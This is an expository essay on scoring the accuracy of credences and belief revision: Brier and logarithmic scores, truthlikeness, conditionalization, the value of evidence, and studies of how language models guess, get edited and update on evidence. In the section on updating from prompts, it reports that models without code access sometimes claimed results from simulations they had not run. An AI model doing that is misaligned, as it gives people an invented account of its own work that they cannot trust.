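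The two scores also differ in how they treat confident mistakes. In a constructed example, two models assign credences to the same ten statements, nine of which are true. The bold model assigns 0.999 to each statement and the cautious model assigns 0.7. The bold model has the better average Brier score, 0.10 against 0.13, but the worse average logarithmic score, 0.69 against 0.44. Its one mistake adds about 1 to its total Brier score and 6.9 to its total logarithmic score. At a credence of exactly 1, the mistake would have made its logarithmic score infinite, and the score would have stayed infinite however well the model judged later statements.

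### Gaining truth and avoiding error

Full beliefs raise a similar choice. William James argued in "The Will to Believe" that we have two aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that they conflict. Someone could miss no truths by believing everything, or make no errors by believing nothing.

The threshold for full belief sets the balance between believing truths and avoiding errors. It equals W/(R + W), where R is the points gained for a true belief and W is the points lost for a false one. If R and W are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If W is nine times R, it is 0.9.

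The values of R and W can also decide whether a revision was an improvement. Suppose a reasoner with ten true beliefs and two false ones becomes more careful and ends up with six true beliefs and no false ones. Its score changes from 10R − 2W to 6R, which is better only if W is more than twice R. Two evaluators who chose different values for R and W could therefore disagree about whether the revision helped, even if they agreed about every fact.

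The same trade-off explains why proper scores for credences disagree. Suppose someone will act on a statement if their credence in it exceeds a threshold t. The penalty is 1 − t for failing to act on a truth and t for acting on a falsehood, which makes t the right threshold. If the statement is true, a credence of x incurs a penalty at every threshold above x. Adding up the penalties over all thresholds from x to 1, with equal weight on each, gives (1 − x)²/2. If the statement is false, the total is x²/2. Both totals are half the Brier score.

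Weighting each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the logarithmic score instead. These weights are largest near 0 and 1, where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that varying the weights generates the proper scores, under some natural assumptions. This is why Levinstein ties the choice of score to the decisions ahead.

The bold and cautious models' credences lead to the same actions when the threshold for acting is below 0.7. Between 0.7 and 0.9, someone relying on the bold model does better, because the benefit of acting on nine truths outweighs the harm of one error. Between 0.9 and 0.999, someone relying on the cautious model does better by not acting. The bold model gets the better Brier score because that score weights all thresholds equally, while the cautious model gets the better logarithmic score because that score gives more weight to extreme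 thresholds.

### Why language models guess

A language model can answer a question or abstain, for example by saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading models encourages them to guess. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In James's terms, W is 0, so the threshold is 0 and any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

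In a made-up example, two models take a test of 100 questions. The guesser gets 40 right and 60 wrong. The careful model gets 35 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 55.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Guesser | Careful model | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −20 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −140 | 5 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −500 | −55 | 0 |

The guesser answers 55 more questions and gets five of them right, or about 9%. These extra guesses therefore raise its score only if the threshold is below about 0.09, but under standard grading it scores higher than the other model.

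Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With this penalty, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above t. They want developers to change existing tests rather than add a few specialized tests for false answers, which would have little influence while the main tests still reward guessing.

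Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a precaution in which the model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. The precaution reduced both errors and correct answers, so it lowered scores under standard grading. When the instructions stated a reward for abstaining, the precaution improved every model's score. When the penalty for a wrong answer was equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four models scored worse without the precaution than if they had always abstained.

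Better grading would not remove every cause of false answers. The 2025 paper also argues that pretraining produces errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds two other explanations. One is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward falsehoods. The other is a proof that no language model can match the correct output on every input, though the proof does not rule out a model that avoids falsehoods by abstaining.

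### Do models follow a stated threshold?

A model can abstain often without weighing its chance of being right. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models, which were told how much abstaining would earn. With the threshold at 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it.

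Without the extra line, the models abstained less at the higher threshold. For one version, up to 40% of the questions received decisions that no consistent rule could produce, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a higher one. Poor confidence estimates don't fully explain this, because the models' choices still barely depended on the threshold when Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was right.

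Moon is an independent researcher working alone, and most of the models had only 3 to 8 billion weights. The four larger models in the 2026 test did abstain more as the threshold rose. But Moon cites several other studies in which stated penalties changed behaviour less than they should have. In one, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when its instructed threshold was only 10%.

Models may instead have thresholds of their own. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), GPT-4o received no threshold, but its confidence strongly predicted whether it would answer. It was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was 77%. A reasoner maximizing its expected score would have that threshold if a wrong answer lost about 3.3 times as many points as a right answer gained.

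A model may therefore abstain more or less often without any change in its credences. A model with a credence of 0.3 in its best answer should guess under standard grading but abstain if a wrong answer loses 1 point. To find out whether retraining improved a model's beliefs, an experimenter should compare its credences before and after retraining, or make it answer every question both times.

### Some truths matter more

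An evaluator may care more about a physical constant than about the number of blades of grass on a lawn, and can weight the score accordingly. If errors about the constant count ten times as much, the weighted Brier score is still proper. For full beliefs, multiplying both R and W by ten leaves the threshold unchanged. But if each of two states is more accurate about a different subject, the weights can determine which state is better.

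A harder problem, raised by Levinstein in 2018 and summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that how much a statement matters can depend on what is true. Statements about a particular person's well-being become very important to someone who meets that person and falls in love, but hardly matter if the two never meet. Weights that vary in this way make the score improper, and the argument that incoherent credences are always dominated no longer works.

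A simple case shows what goes wrong. Suppose that an error about whether a patient has an infection counts three times as much if the infection is present. A doctor with credence p who reports x has an expected score of

3p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²,

which is lowest at x = 3p/(1 + 2p). If p is 0.5, the best report is 0.75. The score rewards the doctor for exaggerating the risk.

One reply is to take such stakes into account when choosing an action. If a missed infection is three times as bad as unnecessary treatment, the doctor should treat whenever the credence in infection exceeds 0.25. A doctor whose credence is 0.5 already has good reason to treat, and raising it to 0.75 would only mislead colleagues facing a different decision. This reply is persuasive for a single decision like the doctor's, but it does not show that importance never depends on what is true.

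### Some falsehoods are closer to the truth

Graham Oddie objects that these scores overlook truthlikeness, or verisimilitude, which is how close a false answer comes to being right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with the flag of Suriname, which has one star. Suppose Dana has credence 0.5 that it has two stars and 0.5 that it has three, while Eli is certain that it has two. Dana's total Brier score is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 and Eli's is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so Dana does better, since lower scores are better. On Oddie's view, however, Eli is closer to the truth, because all his confidence is in the nearer of the two wrong answers.

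Scoring different statements reverses the result. The statements "there is more than one star" and "there are more than two" are both false. Dana's credences in them are 1 and 0.5, for a total penalty of 1.25, while Eli's are 1 and 0, for a total of 1. This is still a proper Brier score, but it penalizes an answer more the further it is from the right number.

James Joyce anticipated the objection in 1998. Copernicus thought the Earth's orbit was a circle and Kepler thought it was an ellipse. Both were wrong, but Kepler was closer. Joyce suggested that Kepler's false belief came with many true ones, such as that the Earth's distance from the Sun varies over the year, so his beliefs as a whole would score better.

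Oddie replies in *What Accuracy Could Not Be* that this fails if every statement counts equally. Suppose that tomorrow will be hot and rainy. Someone certain that it will be hot and dry makes one mistake, and someone certain that it will be cold and dry makes two. But these possibilities can be combined into 15 different statements, such as "hot or rainy", and each person is wrong about eight of them. Scoring only "it will be hot" and "it will rain" ranks the first person closer to the truth, as expected.

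Oddie also proved that this kind of solution has limits. One of his requirements, Weak Proximity, says that a person never becomes less accurate by moving all their credence to whichever possibility they had not ruled out is closest to the truth. Suppose a forecaster is evenly split between "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy", which are equally close to the truth. Credences of 0.5 in heat and 0.5 in rain have a total Brier score of 0.5. If the forecaster becomes certain that it will be hot and dry, the total rises to 1, which Weak Proximity forbids. Oddie showed that no proper score in a wide class can satisfy his requirements. The class includes every weighted Brier score whose weights treat similar statements equally and do not depend on which answer is true. If the weights may depend on the true answer, the proof needs a stronger form of Weak Proximity.

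Weak Proximity is doubtful in this example. The split forecaster is unsure about both heat and rain, while the certain one is completely wrong about rain, and it is reasonable to prefer the split forecaster. Schoenfield argues in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude* that a proper score can value truthlikeness. According to *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy*, she replaces Weak Proximity with the requirement that more truthlike credences are more accurate, other things being equal. Mărginean (2026) also defends combining the two ideas in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*. Douven concludes in *Scoring in Context* that the right way to score probabilities depends heavily on context when some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others.

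### When learning a truth makes a theory worse

Truthlikeness is hard to measure even for full beliefs. Karl Popper proposed that one theory is closer to the truth than another if it implies every truth the other implies and no falsehood the other doesn't, and also implies a further truth or avoids one of the other's falsehoods. Pavel Tichý and David Miller showed in 1974 that, by this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another.

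If a theory implies a falsehood, adding a new truth to it also adds another falsehood, and removing one falsehood while keeping another also removes a truth. Suppose the theory implies a falsehood f, and someone adds a truth t that it did not imply. The new theory also implies "f and t", which is false and which the old theory did not imply. Now suppose someone instead removes a falsehood g while keeping f. The theory must also lose the statement "if f, then g", because together with f it would imply g again. Logicians count that conditional as true because f is false.

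Later accounts use distances instead, and on many of them learning a truth can move a theory further from the truth. Ilkka Niiniluoto, Gustavo Cevolani and others have studied when this happens. For example, someone might believe that the solar system has either 7 or 20 planets, and then learn, correctly, that it does not have 7. So they conclude that it has 20. Since there are 8 planets, they have ruled out the number that was off by 1 and kept the one that is off by 12.

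| Measure of distance from the truth | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest possibility | 1 | 12 |
| Average of the possibilities | 6.5 | 12 |
| Furthest possibility | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of the possibilities | 13 | 12 |

The theory became worse on two of these measures, stayed the same on another and improved on the last. Oddie rejects the sum because it always ranks the more specific of two false theories higher, however far that theory is from the truth. That is a good reason to set the sum aside, but the nearest possibility and the average still rank many other theories differently. The new information was true and the inference was valid, so the error came entirely from the false belief that 7 and 20 were the only possibilities.

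### Belief states of different sizes

A revision can also add or remove opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds up the errors in a belief state, while Levinstein averages them. The choice makes no difference when two states cover the same statements, but both methods fail when the states cover different ones.

Suppose that a reasoner has credences of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in three true statements. Its squared errors are 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01.

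| Belief state | Total error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Original three credences | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Without the credence of 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| With seven trivial truths added | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| No opinions at all | 0 | Undefined |

Deleting any imperfect credence reduces total error, so the best state by that measure has no opinions about anything uncertain. Average error avoids this result, but a reasoner can reduce it by becoming certain of trivial truths, such as "if it is raining, it is raining", or by deleting its least accurate opinions. A language model graded only on the questions it chooses to answer could score 100% by answering one easy question.

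Another approach is to give uninformed opinions a score of 0. A credence of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, so each credence could be scored as 0.25 minus its squared error. A reasoner with a coherent credence of p then expects a score of (p − 0.5)² for it. The reasoner no longer expects to gain by deleting informed opinions, but trivial truths still add 0.25 each. Ten certain and true opinions score 2.5 in total, which is also the expected total for 25,000 credences of 0.51. A reasoner could therefore outscore an expert by having enough barely informed opinions.

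Comparing sets of beliefs of different sizes resembles the problem in population ethics of whether a larger population with worse lives can be better than a smaller one with better lives. Pettigrew's proof about such comparisons, which followed Carr's work, means that every method of making them has drawbacks. An evaluator can weight statements by interest, so that trivial truths count for nothing, but then has to decide which statements are interesting. Keeping the questions fixed is simpler for most experiments, though it ignores what the reasoner learned about everything else.

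### Comparisons that do not depend on the score

Some comparisons come out the same on every reasonable score. Suppose two belief states cover the same statements. If every credence in the first is at least as close to the truth value as its counterpart in the second, and at least one is closer, the first state is more accurate. This holds for the Brier score, the logarithmic score, the absolute difference between credence and truth value, and any other score that always improves as a credence moves towards the truth.

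Few real revisions improve every credence, but the thresholds provide a test that applies to more of them. If relying on one state never leads to a greater loss than relying on another, at any threshold, then the first is at least as good on every proper score of the kind Schervish described, provided the same score is used for each statement. The weather forecasters from the discussion of calibration illustrate this. Ann always gave rain a credence of 0.5, while Ben said 0.8 or 0.2 and Cara exaggerated these to 0.9 or 0.1 on the same days.

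At thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8, relying on Ben leads to smaller losses than relying on Ann, and at other thresholds the losses are the same. Relying on Ben never leads to larger losses than relying on Cara, and it leads to smaller ones wherever her exaggeration changes what someone would do. He therefore beats both on the Brier score, the logarithmic score and any other score that gives some weight to the thresholds where he does better than each of them. Cara beats Ann on the Brier and logarithmic scores, but not on a score that gives nearly all its weight to thresholds just above 0.1 or just below 0.9.

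Whether Cara is better than Ann therefore depends on which decisions matter most to the evaluator. The evaluator's values also determine whether a reasoner should have given up four truths to avoid two errors, whether accuracy about physics makes up for mistakes about lawns, and whether a few well-founded opinions are better than many weak ones. In each case, the evaluator can establish from the facts what each revision gained and lost, but must decide how to weigh the gains against the losses before judging which revision was better.

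## Does revising by the right rule guarantee improvement?

The laws of probability apply to a reasoner's credences at a single time, so they leave open how those credences should change. Conditionalization fills this gap. A reasoner that learns E, and nothing more, sets its new credence in any statement X to

C(X and E) / C(E),

where C stands for its old credences. It discards every possibility in which E is false and keeps the relative weights of the rest.

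In a constructed example, a reasoner has a credence of 0.5 in a hypothesis H and is about to see a test result. The test is positive with chance 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. The reasoner's credence in "H and a positive result" is 0.4, and its credence in a positive result is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. A positive result therefore raises its credence in H to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and a negative one lowers it to 0.2.

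| Case | Chance | New credence in H | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H true, test positive | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| H true, test negative | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| H false, test positive | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| H false, test negative | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The expected score falls from 0.25 to 0.16, which is an improvement. But if H is true, one test in five misleads the reasoner and raises its score to 0.64. The reasoner has then moved away from the truth, even though it learned something true and followed the rule correctly. Conditionalization therefore can't guarantee improvement in every case. Its defenders claim only that no other way of responding to the evidence has a better expected score.

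### Why no other rule has a better expected score

Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved in *Justifying conditionalization* that conditionalization is the only rule that maximizes expected accuracy. They compared updating plans, which fix in advance what credences to adopt after each possible piece of evidence. A plan must give the same credences in any two situations where the evidence is the same, because otherwise the best plan would be to believe whatever is true.

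The proof takes each piece of evidence separately. Suppose a plan gives H a credence of x after a positive result. The positive cases then contribute

0.4(1 − x)² + 0.1x² = 0.5 × [0.8(1 − x)² + 0.2x²]

to the expected score. The part in brackets is the expected Brier score of someone whose credence is 0.8 and who reports x. Since the Brier score is proper, it is lowest when x is 0.8, which is what conditionalization requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* uses the same idea for other proper scores. A bolder plan that moves to 0.9 or 0.1 has an expected score of 0.17, slightly worse than 0.16.

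This argument evaluates every plan by the reasoner's own prior. Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew avoid that in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018) by adding the score of the prior to the score of the credences that the plan produces. If the plan departs from conditionalization, some other pair of prior and plan has a better total in every possible case.

Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.5 in H today and plans to have credence 0.8 tomorrow, whatever it learns. Its two scores add up to 0.29 if H is true and 0.89 if H is false. Credences of 0.65 on both days would total 0.245 and 0.845, which is better either way. The argument shows that the prior and the plan don't fit together, but not which to change. The reasoner could also remove the conflict by starting at 0.8 and treating all evidence as irrelevant.

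Both arguments concern plans made before the evidence arrives, so a reasoner might ask why it should still follow the plan afterwards. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew answer that once it has learned E, it should calculate expected accuracy only over the possibilities in which E is true. Conditionalization again gives the highest expected accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this result also holds for reasoners who give extra weight to bad outcomes, although the best plan for them to make in advance is a different rule.

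The guarantee covers a reasoner's whole procedure, so conditionalization can lose its advantage if another part is faulty. Igor Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers simulated groups whose members tossed similarly biased coins, updated on their own results and then averaged their credences with those of other members. Updating by a rule that favours the best explanation worked better than conditionalizing. Pettigrew replied that averaging is the wrong response to other people's credences, and that the rival rule only compensated for this mistake. His reply seems correct, but a developer who cannot fix one part of a system might still do better by adjusting another.

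### Why free evidence is expected to help

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that a coherent reasoner never expects to make a worse decision by looking at free evidence first. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had already reached the result in an unpublished note, and that Janina Hosiasson gave an early version of the argument in 1931.

Suppose a treatment gains 10 points if H is true and loses 20 if it is false. At a credence of 0.5 in H, treating has an expected value of −5, so it is better to do nothing and score 0. With a free test, a doctor can treat only after a positive result, which raises the credence to 0.8. Treating then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and half of all results are positive, so the test is worth 2 points. A free test that could not change the decision would neither raise nor lower the expected value.

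Myrvold (2010), in *Epistemic Values and the Value of Learning*, proved that free learning never has negative expected epistemic value. If epistemic value is measured by a proper score, this follows from Greaves and Wallace's theorem that conditionalization has an expected score at least as good as any other plan's, since one such plan is to keep the old credences whatever happens.

Under the Brier score, the expected gain from evidence that would move a credence from p to q is (p − q)², averaged over the possible results. This follows from the earlier algebra, which showed that someone with a credence of q expects to score (p − q)² worse by reporting p instead of q. In the example, the credence always moves by 0.3, so the expected gain is 0.09, the difference between 0.25 and 0.16. A reasoner can use this calculation to choose between experiments, since it expects the one with the largest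 average squared change in credence to improve its accuracy most.

Good's theorem has exceptions. Gathering evidence usually takes time, effort or money, and people who are averse to risk may sometimes be better off not looking even when it takes none of these. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* rejects the general claim because the proof relies on assumptions that can fail. For example, looking may change the facts, as when someone opens the oven to check on a cake and makes it sink. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the better advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. On this view, looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing that.

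### What the theorems assume about evidence

In their argument, Greaves and Wallace assume that the evidence is true, that the reasoner becomes certain of it, and that it comes from a known list of alternatives, exactly one of which is true.

Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, drops the first and last of these assumptions. She suggests that a rational person could leave open both that the strongest thing they will learn is P and that it is "P and Q". P and "P and Q" are not mutually exclusive, because the second implies the first. In such cases, the rule with the best expected accuracy is to conditionalize on the fact that one learned P, instead of on P itself. When the original assumptions hold, the two rules agree.

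The Monty Hall puzzle illustrates the difference. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize. The host knows where the prize is and opens an empty door from the other two, choosing at random if both are empty. Suppose he opens door 3. Conditionalizing on "the prize is not behind door 3" gives doors 1 and 2 a credence of 1/2 each. Conditionalizing on "the host opened door 3" gives door 1 a credence of 1/3 and door 2 a credence of 2/3. The second approach has an expected Brier score of 0.148, compared with 0.167 for the first (lower is better).

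The same approach helps when evidence may be false. If clerks record one test result in ten wrongly, a reasoner that sees a positive result on record learns something true about the record, even if the test was negative. A reasoner that conditionalizes on the record should move to 0.74 instead of 0.8. However, Schoenfield's rule requires people to be certain of what they have learned. Dmitri Gallow doubts that they can always follow such a plan, since their evidence may not rule out their having received different evidence.

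Evidence can also leave the reasoner uncertain about what it observed. Suppose it sees the test strip in poor light and becomes 70% confident that the strip is positive. Richard Jeffrey proposed weighting the two possible posteriors by this confidence, which gives 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. Leitgeb and Pettigrew instead chose, from all the credences that fit the new 70% confidence, those with the best expected score according to the prior. Under the Brier score, this leaves the credence in H at 0.5, as if the strip had no bearing on H. Levinstein rejected the Brier score because of this conflict with Jeffrey's rule. Pettigrew later showed that the method doesn't yield Jeffrey's rule under any proper score that adds up the scores of individual credences, so the fault may lie in the method. Jason Konek has the reasoner add a statement about the experience itself, "I learned that", and update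 on it.

The theorems do not assume that the prior is any good. Suppose the test is worthless, and comes out positive half the time whether or not H is true, but the reasoner still believes the original figures. The result is true, certain and one of two known alternatives, so the reasoner meets every assumption about evidence. It expects a score of 0.16, but its credence of 0.8 or 0.2 is on the wrong side half the time, so its average score is

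0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.34.

This is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by ignoring the test. If the reasoner treats the test as 80% reliable but the test is right a fraction *a* of the time, the reasoner's average score is 0.64 − 0.6*a*, which is better than 0.25 only when *a* is above 0.65. A reasoner can therefore overestimate the reliability of its evidence somewhat and still gain from it, but too large an overestimate makes its score worse.

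### The expected posterior equals the prior

Before the test, the reasoner has a credence of 0.5 in each result. Its expected posterior in H is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as its prior. This is the martingale property, and it holds for any reasoner that plans to conditionalize on exactly one of several alternatives, E₁ to Eₙ. Multiplying the credence in each alternative by the posterior it would produce, and adding up, gives

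Σ C(Eᵢ) × C(H given Eᵢ) = Σ C(H and Eᵢ) = C(H).

A reasoner can expect to change its mind, but not in a particular direction. If it is sure that further research will make it more confident in H, it should be more confident already. The plan to move from 0.5 to 0.8 whatever happens breaks this rule. An observer who knows that H is true would expect a posterior of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so the evidence tends to move the reasoner towards the truth. The reasoner can't use this because it doesn't know whether H is true.

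Bas van Fraassen proposed a related requirement, that a prior should be a mixture of the posteriors a reasoner might come to have. Pettigrew proved that any reasoner who violates it is dominated, even if the reasoner may become certain of something false. Predictable changes of credence are therefore a fault, and an evaluator can detect them without knowing whether H is true. The Martingale Score is based on this idea. But meeting the requirement does not guarantee accuracy. The reasoner with the worthless test also moves to 0.8 half the time and to 0.2 half the time, so its average posterior equals its prior, but its accuracy gets worse.

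### Same rule, same evidence, different conclusions

Conditionalization turns a prior and some evidence into a posterior, so two reasoners with different priors can both follow it perfectly and still disagree. The two reasoners in the table start with different credences in H but agree that each positive test result multiplies the odds of H by 4 and each negative result divides them by 4.

| Positive results minus negative results | Prior of 0.5 | Prior of 0.01 |
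|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 10 | Above 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

If H is true, it takes about 17 tests on average to get ten more positive results than negative ones. By then the two reasoners nearly agree, although they were far apart after one test.

Convergence theorems generalise this. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two coherent reasoners give zero credence to exactly the same possibilities, each is certain that their predictions will converge as they share more evidence. Many Bayesians conclude that the choice of prior matters less and less as evidence accumulates. But the theorem puts no limit on how long convergence takes, and it does not help a reasoner who gave the truth a credence of zero, because conditionalization can never raise a credence from zero.

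Reasoners whose predictions converge may still disagree about what explains the evidence. Suppose two people each have a credence of 0.5 in H, but think the test's labels may have been swapped, in which case it is positive with chance 0.2 if H is true and 0.8 if H is false. One is 90% confident that the labels are correct and the other only 10%. After a long series in which 80% of the results are positive, both will expect about 80% of future results to be positive. But "H is true and the labels are correct" and "H is false and the labels are swapped" predict exactly the same results, so no number of tests can favor one over the other. The first person ends with a credence of 0.9 in H and the second with 0.1. Only a different kind of evidence, such as an inspection of the labels, could resolve their disagreement.

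### Does evidence fix one rational answer?

When two reasoners with the same evidence follow the same rule to different conclusions, defenders of the Uniqueness Thesis think that at least one of them started with an irrational prior. Permissivists think that both may be rational.

One argument for uniqueness appeals to caution. Pettigrew proved that a reasoner who wants to make the worst possible score as good as it can be, under a proper score that treats all possibilities alike, must begin with equal credence in every possibility. For a single yes-or-no question, credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score no worse than 0.25, while credences of 0.6 and 0.4 can score as badly as 0.36. This picks out one prior, and conditionalization then determines which credences the reasoner should have after any given evidence.

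But caring only about the worst case is extreme. Someone who did so would prefer a sure £2 to a gamble that pays £1 if the number of stars is even and £1,000,000 if it is odd. Pettigrew also considered rules that give some weight to better outcomes. If rationality allows a range of such weights, it also allows a range of priors. Equal credences also depend on how the possibilities are divided. If a ball's colour is unknown, the credence that it is red is 1/2 when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but 1/3 when they are "red", "green" and "blue".

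If permissivism is right and the same evidence permits credences of both 0.8 and 0.04, a reasoner seems to have no good reason to keep the one it has. Permissivists can reply that neither a reasoner at 0.8 nor one at 0.04 would see switching as an improvement. A reasoner with a credence of 0.8 expects a Brier score of 0.16 if it keeps that credence and about 0.74 if it switches to 0.04. This explains why each reasoner keeps its credence, but it would explain equally well why someone with an absurd prior refuses to change their mind. The considerations about risk favour permissivism unless someone can show that only one attitude to risk is rational. Anyone who compares an artificial reasoner with "the" correct posterior should therefore state which prior that posterior came from.

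### What is a correct edit?

Hase and colleagues faced this problem when they asked what a language model should believe after an edit. They described 12 open problems with model editing. Several concern the model itself, such as whether it has beliefs at all and whether to change its token probabilities or its stated confidence. Others would remain even if the model clearly had beliefs.

A surprising conclusion after an edit might come from a faulty revision or follow reasonably from the model's background beliefs. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing study that had checked those beliefs. Some edits also have consequences that nobody can work out. For example, nobody can say what the Apollo missions would have brought back if the moon were made of cheese. Researchers may want to test editing methods on such central beliefs, but they have no standard for judging the results.

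An edit also usually comes with no indication of its source. A developer who tells a model that the Space Needle is in London wants it to obey, but the model should resist if a member of the public tells it the same thing. Existing tests did not distinguish these situations or control for how much computation each method used.

Test data are hard to produce too. Experts may disagree about how likely a newly discovered vertebrate is to be venomous, and if their answers form two clusters, an average represents neither. One dataset labels as true the claim that half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck, although people dispute what that means. Almost all the tests also measured how well a method could replace a true answer with a false one, which earlier work had found easier than correcting a mistake.

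### A small world with exact answers

Hase and colleagues therefore built an artificial world in which they could calculate the right posterior. They took people, places and properties from Wikidata, a public database, and specified which properties depended on others. For example, a person's place of education affected their likely occupation, and their place of birth affected their citizenship. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world, some of them deliberately false, and trained a small language model with 83 million weights on them. The model memorised over 90% of the 100,000 basic facts.

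Hase and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. The model starts with one imaginary observation of each possible answer and adds the number of sentences that give that answer. Suppose there are three possible universities, and eight sentences say that Arthur studied at the first, two say the second and none says the third. The credence in the first is (8 + 1)/(10 + 3), or 0.69. They treated an edit as new evidence with a stated weight, such as 1,000 further sentences. Such an edit in favour of the third university would raise the credence in it to 1,001/1,013, or 0.99. The new credence that Arthur is an architect is then the average of the universities' shares of architects, weighted by the credence that he went to each one.

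They then edited the language model with a common method that adjusts a small part of its weights, and compared its probabilities with the Bayesian ones in 5,000 test cases. The table shows the cases where the edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, such as a person's occupation after a change to their education.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
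| Edited fact: share of answers matching the Bayesian model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Dependent fact: share of answers matching the Bayesian model | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Edited fact: average gap from the Bayesian credence | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Dependent fact: average gap from the Bayesian credence | 0.34 | 0.59 |

The edits almost always changed the sentence they targeted, but almost never changed the beliefs that depended on it. In one case, the model accepted that Grace Stone Coates had attended a different university, but didn't change her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, as it should have. It also didn't accept the sentence stating that the new claim about her education was true. The edits did little damage to the model's beliefs about other people.

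These results come from one editing method, one small model and one choice of Bayesian model. The language model also handled "not", "and" and "or" incoherently before any edit, so editing did not cause all of its incoherence. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better. The later experiments, which implanted claims by retraining Llama 3.3 70B on thousands of documents, suggest that training on more material can extend a new belief to more related claims than adjusting the model on a single sentence.

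### Can language models update on evidence in a prompt?

A capable model can now apply the rule almost perfectly to evidence in its prompt if it has the relevant probabilities. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* with ProteinWorld, a set of worlds with made-up protein classes. They invented each world, so the model could not have memorised it. The prompt gave the model a prior over eight classes, the chances of each experimental result and the results so far. The model had to state its posterior, which the researchers compared with the exact answer.

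After a few experiments, models that answered immediately had over 30 percentage points less credence in the true class than an ideal Bayesian reasoner choosing its own experiments. With reasoning turned on, recent open models came very close to the exact posterior, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal reasoner throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

In a harder version, no formula gives the exact answer, so a reasoner has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this. But when the models had no way to run code, they sometimes reported the results of simulations they had not run. When Gemini could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

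Filbry and colleagues also used the game of twenty questions, in which no outside source supplies the probabilities. They asked each model how likely each answer was for each animal, then checked whether its later credences followed from those estimates. Reasoning helped here too, but less, and the best model stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This test measures whether a model's credences follow from its own assumptions, which could be wrong.

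Coherence also depends on whether related questions are asked in the same conversation. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related forecasts in separate conversations, more than half of the sets were incoherent for almost every model and law of probability they tested. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma. A model's forecasts can therefore obey the laws of probability within one conversation even if the model has no stable prior that carries over to the next.

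### Judging how strong the evidence is

Scientists are rarely given the chances of each result, so they have to judge how strongly a finding supports a hypothesis. Current models are much worse at this. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill using published biological data on how drugs affect genes, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are linked to which traits. Each case states a hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces a gene's activity in one type of cell, and then reveals up to 16 results from related experiments. After each result, the model gives the probability that the hypothesis is true.

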